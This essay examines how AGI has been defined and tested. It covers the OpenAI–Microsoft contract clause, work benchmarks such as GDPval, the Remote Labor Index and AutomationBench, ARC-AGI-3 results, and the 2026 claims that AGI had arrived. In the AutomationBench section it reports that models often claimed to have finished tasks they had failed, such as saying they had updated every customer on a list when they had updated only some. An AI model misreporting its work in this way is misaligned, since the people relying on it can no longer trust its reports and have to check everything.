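In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

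Profit is easier to measure than performance at most economically valuable work, but it is a poor sign of general intelligence. Apple makes about $100 billion a year, largely by selling phones. An AGI might earn much less if several companies had one and competition drove the price down. Measuring profit would still have required a forecast, because the reported wording was about the ability to generate profits.

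On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also became less vulnerable, because it would now keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Several other terms still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would have the exclusive right to offer developers access to OpenAI's models until AGI.
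- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- The companies would continue to share revenue until the panel verified AGI.

The announcement did not name the experts or describe the test they would apply. On 27 February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed.

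Two months later, on 27 April, the companies dropped the clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was a dispute about cloud computing. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, and Microsoft was concerned that this might breach their contract.

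Under the clause's original terms, Microsoft might have had to stop using technology on which it had built its own products. Even after October 2025, it could have lost its exclusive position, its access to research, and 20% of what OpenAI earned from its products. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, in a report The Irish Times published as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*.

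If AGI came late, or if the panel rejected OpenAI's claim to have achieved it, OpenAI would have had to keep paying Microsoft and would have remained tied to Azure, which was an obstacle to a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. In April OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early by achieving AGI, but gained the right to sell through any cloud provider.

The clause therefore gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, so neither company could be a neutral judge. An independent panel was an improvement, but independent experts also disagree about what AGI is. Vague terms such as "reasonable" can work in contracts because courts have long experience of applying them, but courts have no such experience with AGI. A contract that depends on technical progress would be better if it named a particular test, a pass mark and someone to run it. Microsoft and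 OpenAI settled on calendar dates instead. Brockman's talk of the "AGI era" that September had no effect on what either company owed the other.

### GDPval

Researchers have started to measure directly how well AI does paid work. OpenAI built the benchmark GDPval. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, and Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, built AutomationBench.

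| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 240 freelance projects, mostly design, video, audio and similar work | More than 600 private office tasks in simulated software |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | Not reported |
| Requirement for success | Experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's, or call it a tie | Judges find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's | Every required change is correct |
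| Best result | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 43% to 68%, depending on the department (December 2026) |

*GDPval* (2025) draws its occupations from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of America's GDP. People in those occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a customer, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards from the World Health Organization.

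*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the 74% belongs to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. Only the wins count as outperforming people, but 60% is still most of the tasks. This doesn't satisfy the Charter, because OpenAI chose occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. The tasks also come with everything needed to do them, apart from what a web search can find. About 5% of the tasks give models a further advantage because they ask about a period that was still in the future when they were written. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

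OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic found this odd in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), since the benchmark is OpenAI's own test of the kind of work in its definition of AGI. The omission doesn't mean Astra did badly. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Astra on GDPval tasks, it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Artificial Analysis ranks models against each other, so its results don't show how often Astra would beat a professional.

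### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents mostly on work that freelancers had already done for clients. The researchers recruited 358 people through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past projects, including the original instructions and the finished product. One freelancer had spent 60 hours making a 3D model of earbuds and five animations to advertise them. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

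This benchmark is more realistic than GDPval because it uses real projects, but Mazeika and colleagues had to exclude a lot of remote work. They left out projects that require talking to a client, such as tutoring, and projects whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The index reports that 46% of failures involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 36% involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped too early. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, nearly twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

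Some of this improvement came from giving the agents more time and better tools. The first agents had an hour and a budget of $30 for each project. The later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, because it costs more to use for the same amount of text. With only 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 15.8% by almost five points in either direction. These are good reasons not to extrapolate the trend precisely, but an increase from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year is too large to be due to chance.

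Cheap and expensive projects also count equally toward the percentage. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, while some cost more than $10,000. An agent that completed only the cheapest sixth would earn far less than a sixth of the money, so the index has the same ambiguity as the word "most" in the Charter. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate the total dollar value of the projects each agent completes.

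Judging the work is also difficult. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail. Using an automated judge it had built, the Center for AI Safety estimated that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 17.9% of projects, while human judges put the figure at 6.3%. An employer who only glanced at the results could easily overestimate the work too.

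### AutomationBench

AutomationBench tests AI agents on routine office work that most businesses need. Each agent gets one instruction to carry out in a simulated company's email, spreadsheets, calendars and customer records. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a sale to Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The records contain three customers with similar names, and one of the two exchange rates on file is out of date. The rule about which team to notify is in an old email. The agent must satisfy six conditions, including not emailing the wrong teams.

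*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) gives no partial credit, because businesses don't want partly completed workflows. This makes the benchmark much harder, since an agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of six independent conditions would meet all six only 53% of the time. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on Zapier's private tasks, but counted the share of objectives they met without breaking any rules. Fable 5 scored 48.6% on that measure, while OpenAI lists it at 17.4% on the version without partial credit.

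The best strict score was 9.9% in April 2026. By September, OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra. In Zapier's results from early December, the top score in each department ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. Even a model that matched the top score in every department would have scored no more than about 58% overall.

The low scores in April were partly deliberate. Shepard and Salimans had made tasks harder when models solved them too easily, for example by adding irrelevant records and misleading names. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored 1.5% on the main benchmark, got 97% on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions.

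A more worrying result was that models usually claimed to have succeeded when they had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 72% of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Typically, a model would update only some of the eight customers on a list, then write a summary as if it had updated them all. A manager can work with an assistant who admits finishing only half the list, but when an assistant falsely reports success, someone has to check all the work.

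### Tasks and jobs

In all these benchmarks, somebody has already decided what needs doing and written it down. Much of an actual job is working out what needs doing. An accountant may have to notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing, remember why last year's figures looked strange, and explain a mistake to the tax office. Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would mostly change what people do at work. Workers would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

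In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. AI became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals were still training large numbers of radiologists in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists discuss cases with other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

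But workers could lose their jobs to AI even if no machine can do a whole job. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and an AI outperforms people at nine of them. The AI cannot do any complete job, but if its work needed no checking, one person could do the remaining task for ten jobs. Employers would then need only a tenth as many people for the same amount of work.

Technology can also replace work without doing it the way people did. In a contribution for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms the whole process, so comparing its abilities with a person's may not predict how useful it will be. Email, for example, took over much of the work of delivering letters without matching a postal worker's ability to walk from door to door.

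### Does adoption lag behind capability?

People who think AI can already do most office work have to explain why so many office workers still have jobs. They usually reply that adoption lags behind capability. Companies have to rewrite their procedures, regulators have to approve new systems, and customers may want to deal with a person. American factories didn't get large gains from electricity until about forty years after the first power stations opened, partly because they had to redesign their buildings around electric motors.

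The Charter's definition does allow for this, because it requires systems to outperform people, not replace them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, with close to 53% of the population using it within three years of its reaching the mass market. But someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as a user, and that is very different from letting AI run a department.

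Fable 5 failed about five out of six freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Slow adoption can't explain those failures, because nobody has to persuade a manager or wait for a regulator before the agent can start. It gets the files and a computer, and its work is judged against a set standard. Failures on these benchmarks are therefore much stronger evidence about what AI can do than employment figures, which are weak evidence because they also depend on how quickly employers adopt it.

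If AI ever comes to outperform people at most work, it may not happen on a particular day. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks, drawn from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. The researchers found little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks, and concluded that AI mainly improves gradually across many tasks at once. If other kinds of work follow the same pattern, a system could pass the halfway point in the Charter's definition without anyone noticing.

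The most direct evidence would come from giving AI systems whole jobs for several months, with real colleagues and customers, and comparing them with new employees. This would be expensive and sometimes dangerous, but it is close to what Nilsson proposed. The test would also have to include jobs such as cleaning houses and helping roofers, because GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and AutomationBench cover only work that people can do on a computer.

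## Has AGI already been reached?

People have been announcing AGI since at least 2023. The early claims were mostly about the range of tasks a model could do. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4. They gave it problems it was unlikely to have memorised, such as how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, or how to draw a unicorn by writing code. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early but incomplete AGI. They also found that it was bad at planning ahead, so they did not claim that it matched a person. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and outsiders could not repeat the experiments because the version they had tested wasn't public.

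Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further that October and declared that AGI had already arrived. They compared language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far less capable than later ones but already general-purpose.

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a commentary in *Nature* that AI already had human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments.) They pointed out that no person is perfect or knows every subject, and said it was unreasonable to require either of a machine. This is a good answer to people who treat any mistake as proof that a system isn't intelligent, but it is less convincing about gaps that hardly any healthy adult has, such as being unable to remember last week.

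### What Huang and Brockman meant

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has twice said that AGI has been achieved. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Geo News, 2026). He was thinking of an agent that makes an app that is popular for a while and then "kind of dies away" (R&D World). He also said that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero percent.

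This is a very low standard. A program that made thousands of simple apps might meet it if one of them happened to succeed, even if the program could do nothing else.

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". This time he credited Astra, which he said OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. He had deleted an earlier post that said 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he also promised 400,000 more chips. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly does, which doesn't make him wrong, but he gave no definition or test for checking the claim.

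Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era", but his other comments were more careful. According to Fried, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler.

Brockman came closest to defining AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't turned out that way. He cares about whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to that person's needs. He considers it a detail whether the system stores what it learns in the model itself or in notes.

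This has little to do with the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which is about paid work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra.

### The ARC puzzles

The best evidence that Astra is more general than earlier models comes from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that François Chollet started in 2019 to test how well a system learns something unfamiliar.

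In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, changes the first grid in each pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for one of these puzzles and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2 (2025), which often combines several rules.

In 2020, the winner of the first public competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly helped. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reasoned at length before answering.

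However, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that some later success came from practice. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The foundation found a sign of such training when it tested Google's Gemini 3. ARC's files represent each colour by a number, and Gemini matched numbers to colours correctly in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned ARC or explained the code. Gemini must have seen a lot of ARC material during training, whether or not Google intended it to.

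### What an agent does in ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The instructions tell it that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning.

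The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and that some things pursue goals. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has at least six levels. A player can sometimes get through the first by luck, but later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

ARC Prize scores each completed level with the formula

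level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

so an agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets only 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels have more weight. In a game with six levels, the last counts for about 29% of the score and the first for about 5%. An agent can make up for a slow level by playing another one faster than the baseline, but only to a limited extent, and it gets nothing for levels it doesn't finish.

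A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that an agent won 60% of the games, since an agent could win every game and still score only 25% if it always took twice as many actions as the baseline. momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objects that this scoring penalizes performance below the human level and hides performance above it, which makes the benchmark almost pass-or-fail. ARC Prize squares the ratio to avoid rewarding agents for trying everything until something works, which is roughly what the two best entries in a 2025 preview competition did.

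### Who the humans were

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The participants did not know the games were a test for AI. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true only in the sense that at least one person solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the twelve who played another did. Across all the public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder.

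The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The baseline excludes people who got stuck, so the typical member of the public would score far below 100%.

Astra's success in beating this baseline on 96% of levels is therefore more impressive than it sounds. With its reasoning carried over between moves, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that won the games to need more exploration than people do, but it found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

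### Why Astra has two scores

The gap between Astra's 62.7% and its 99.9% comes from whether the harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness discards that reasoning after each move, so the model has to rely on its notes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps it.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

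| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra does almost equally well at every reasoning setting. Its main problem with the standard harness therefore seems to be losing track of what it has worked out, which more reasoning partly makes up for. Yet it does better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking in its reply, where it can still read it on the next turn.

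Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did too. But Sol got 7.8% with the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a huge improvement. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

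OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it tested every company's model under the same conditions, without provider-specific settings. It now publishes results both with and without such settings.

ARC Prize originally distrusted harnesses because people can build their own knowledge of the games into them. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. This objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about the games and uses features available to any developer. The 99.9% figure is therefore more relevant to what Astra can do in practice, while the lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

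Neither figure shows that Astra is uniquely capable. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5, an older model from Anthropic, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built, although it had scored only 30.2% under standard conditions.

### Why a perfect score isn't proof

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Before Astra, it presented the gap between people and AI on these games as proof that AGI did not yet exist. Astra has closed that gap, but ARC Prize does not claim it is AGI. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "We lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

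ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove AGI, so it is not changing its standard now. Its position is also logical, because a system that learns simple games as well as people do might still fail at many other things. Failing to learn the games that well does show that a system can't learn every skill as well as people do.

The games also have fixed rules, a definite way to win and a small set of possible moves, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. But someone learning to be a nurse or a manager has to deal with people who change their minds, goals that conflict and mistakes that may go unnoticed for months.

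Outsiders also can't tell how much a company has prepared its model for the test. ARC Prize keeps most of the games private and makes them different from the public ones, so a model can't simply memorise them. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar invented games. ARC Prize tries to discount such preparation, but it can't inspect a company's training data. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra.

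### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the annual AGI conferences, compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) begins by noting that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence. It also acknowledges that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

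The society had no results for Astra itself on two of the best-known tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, so it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something that its designers can't explain from how they built it.

The comparison also covers much older and more practical proposals, including Nilsson's employment test, tests in which a robot makes coffee or earns a degree, driving, and the Piaget-MacGyver Room, where a machine has to solve unfamiliar problems with whatever is in the room. The society says that Astra has not been directly evaluated on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Some of the tests require a body, so Astra cannot do them unless somebody connects it to a suitable robot.

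Most of the other evidence comes from OpenAI, whose figures include:

- 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer
- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, two further tests of AI agents
- 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, with the help of tools.

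These results cover a wide range of work, which counts in favour of generality, but few include an ordinary adult's score for comparison. A Fortune journalist also compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five of the published metrics after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the conditions.

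Independent results were more mixed. The Next Web reports that Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. But Astra did worse than Sol at banking support and at reasoning about very long texts.

### The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof

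Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which helped create the impression that AGI had arrived. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem, which has a $1 million prize, is to determine whether the equations always have smooth solutions or whether a fluid's speed could become infinite at some point.

But according to OpenAI, an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to translate it into a formal language and verify it. When the AGI Society published its comparison, independent mathematicians had yet to check the work.

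The proof may well be evidence that OpenAI is closer to AGI than Astra's results suggest, but it isn't evidence that Astra is AGI. If a company could combine the achievements of all its systems, Google could have claimed general intelligence years ago based on AlphaGo, AlphaFold and a translation program. A model that proves great theorems isn't necessarily good at anything else, so the unreleased model would need the same range of tests as Astra.

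### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI than Marcus. They chose ten tasks and, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, grouped them by the ability each would require.

| Ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
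| Human expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The very best humans | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. Ten completely separate programs would not count, though developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on progress in robotics.

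When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. A forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, reproduces his comments. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access to Astra while sceptics had not.

Astra's results are relevant to at least two of the tasks. It learned ARC Prize's games quickly, but the task covers "almost any" video game, which would include ones that are fast, three-dimensional or full of dialogue. It also helped to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

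After Huang's announcement in September, Marcus accused him of offering "no evidence and no definitions" and pointed people to the ten tasks in the bet. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester objects that some of these tasks are closer to superintelligence. It adds that Marcus had helped to write a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult before he turned to the tasks.

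Forrester is right that eight tasks out of ten is too high a threshold for ordinary AGI. A system that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the four that only the best humans can do. Probably no one alive could do eight. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that passing would be strong evidence of generality, so failing isn't strong evidence against it. The four tasks for ordinary adults are more useful here, because a machine that can't follow a film clearly lacks an ability that ordinary adults have.

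Marcus's complaint about Huang is valid whatever one thinks of the bet. Anyone who announces AGI should say what they mean by the term and give evidence that it has been reached.

### Simple failures, creativity and efficiency

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he would "eat [his] hat" if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old could do that Astra couldn't.

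He is probably right, given how uneven AI models have been so far. But his prediction matters only if AGI has to match people at everything, which Morris and colleagues, for example, would probably not require. How serious a failure is matters more than whether one exists. It would hardly matter if Astra couldn't solve a certain kind of children's riddle, but it would matter a lot if it couldn't remember an instruction or tell when it was being tricked, since almost every job involves doing both.

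Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it does only what he could do, but faster. This is a strange objection to the claim that a machine has human-level intelligence. Goertzel is a mathematician and programmer with decades of experience, and an AI that could do everything he can would satisfy almost any definition of AGI. Presumably he means that Astra hasn't surprised him.

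He also says that Astra lacks a creative spark. This is a better objection, but it is hard to test, and plenty of people with general intelligence never produce an original idea in science or art. If creativity means finding a way to solve an unfamiliar problem, Astra showed some in ARC Prize's games. It invented an algebraic shorthand to keep track of objects and plan its moves. In another test, when the researchers let it run code, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols in the maze game.

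Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet or use so much computing power. Astra needs less experience than people to learn one of ARC Prize's games, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid people less than $13 per attempt, plus the bonus for winning. This counts against Astra under Chollet's definition, which is about efficiency, but matters little under definitions based on what a system can do. Costs may also fall.

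### Claims since October 2026

In November the argument moved on to other models and to superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, though he didn't say which model he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

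Yann LeCun replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence. He pointed out that no car can drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that other users answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars are already carrying passengers. These replies weaken the comparison with teenage drivers but not the point about robots. In any case, a proof by a mathematician working with an AI doesn't show what the AI could have done alone, and even an AI that was superhuman at mathematics could be narrow.

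Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, made a more modest claim about another Anthropic model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. When he asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console, it succeeded on the first attempt without any instructions for the device. When he told it to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, because it was still well below human ability at important parts of many tasks.

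He was right to state a definition before giving a verdict. The table below does the same for Astra, listing the main definitions of AGI and whether it meets each one. "Untested" means that the available results don't settle the question.

| Definition or test | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: able to attempt an open-ended range of tasks | It writes, programs, operates a computer and learns unfamiliar games | Met |
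| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging AGI": at least equal to an unskilled person at most mental tasks | The chatbots of 2023 already qualified | Met |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI": at least equal to the median skilled adult at most mental tasks | Strong results in several fields, but there is no agreed list of tasks | Untested |
| Turing test | Only earlier GPT models have results | Untested |
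| Legg and Hutter's formula | Nobody can calculate the score, and there is no pass mark | Untested |
| ARC Prize: able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | It beat the human baseline on simple games, which are a small part of what people learn | Untested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten mental domains | GPT-5 scored 57%; Astra still makes false statements, which would cost it marks | Untested, but probably not met |
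| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Partial evidence on two tasks; the bet runs until the end of 2027 | Untested |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | It completed 41.4% of the office tasks in AutomationBench and can't do physical work by itself | Not met |
| Nilsson's employment test: able to do the jobs people do for pay | It can't do jobs such as cleaning houses or helping roofers | Not met |
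| Gubrud: usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | It fails at many routine office tasks and has no body | Not met |

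## Does skill gained on one kind of task carry over to others?

A model can be good at many kinds of task either because learning one made it better at others, which is called transfer, or because its developers trained it on each kind separately. The claim that narrow progress leads to general ability depends on transfer. Without transfer, a company might still build a very useful model by training it on one job after another, but it would have to train the model again whenever new jobs appeared.

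### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions, and then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. During a match, a search procedure looked ahead using one network that picked out promising moves and another that estimated who was winning.

AlphaZero (2017) used no human games. DeepMind gave it only the rules, and it started with random moves and learned from the results of playing against itself. The same algorithm beat the leading programs in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training, though on thousands of specialised chips.

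MuZero (2019) planned without being given the rules. It learned to predict the rewards and good moves that would follow an action, and used those predictions to look ahead. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

DeepMind's method became more general each time, but it never produced a general system, because DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game. The network trained on chess could not play shogi, even though both games are about trapping a king and a good chess player would learn shogi faster than someone new to both games. Similarly, a college may be able to train both plumbers and dentists without any of its graduates being able to do both jobs.

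### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers converted words, images, button presses and arm movements into sequences of numbers and trained the network to predict what came next. Gato learned the games and robot tasks mostly by imitating recordings of specialist programs. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks.

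Gato is a general system, but there is little sign that learning one task helped it with others. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a specialist version trained only on Atari data did so on 44. If the other tasks had taught Gato much about Atari, it should have done better than the specialist. Gato was small for a language model, with 1.2 billion adjustable numbers, so learning many tasks may have left less room in the network for each one.

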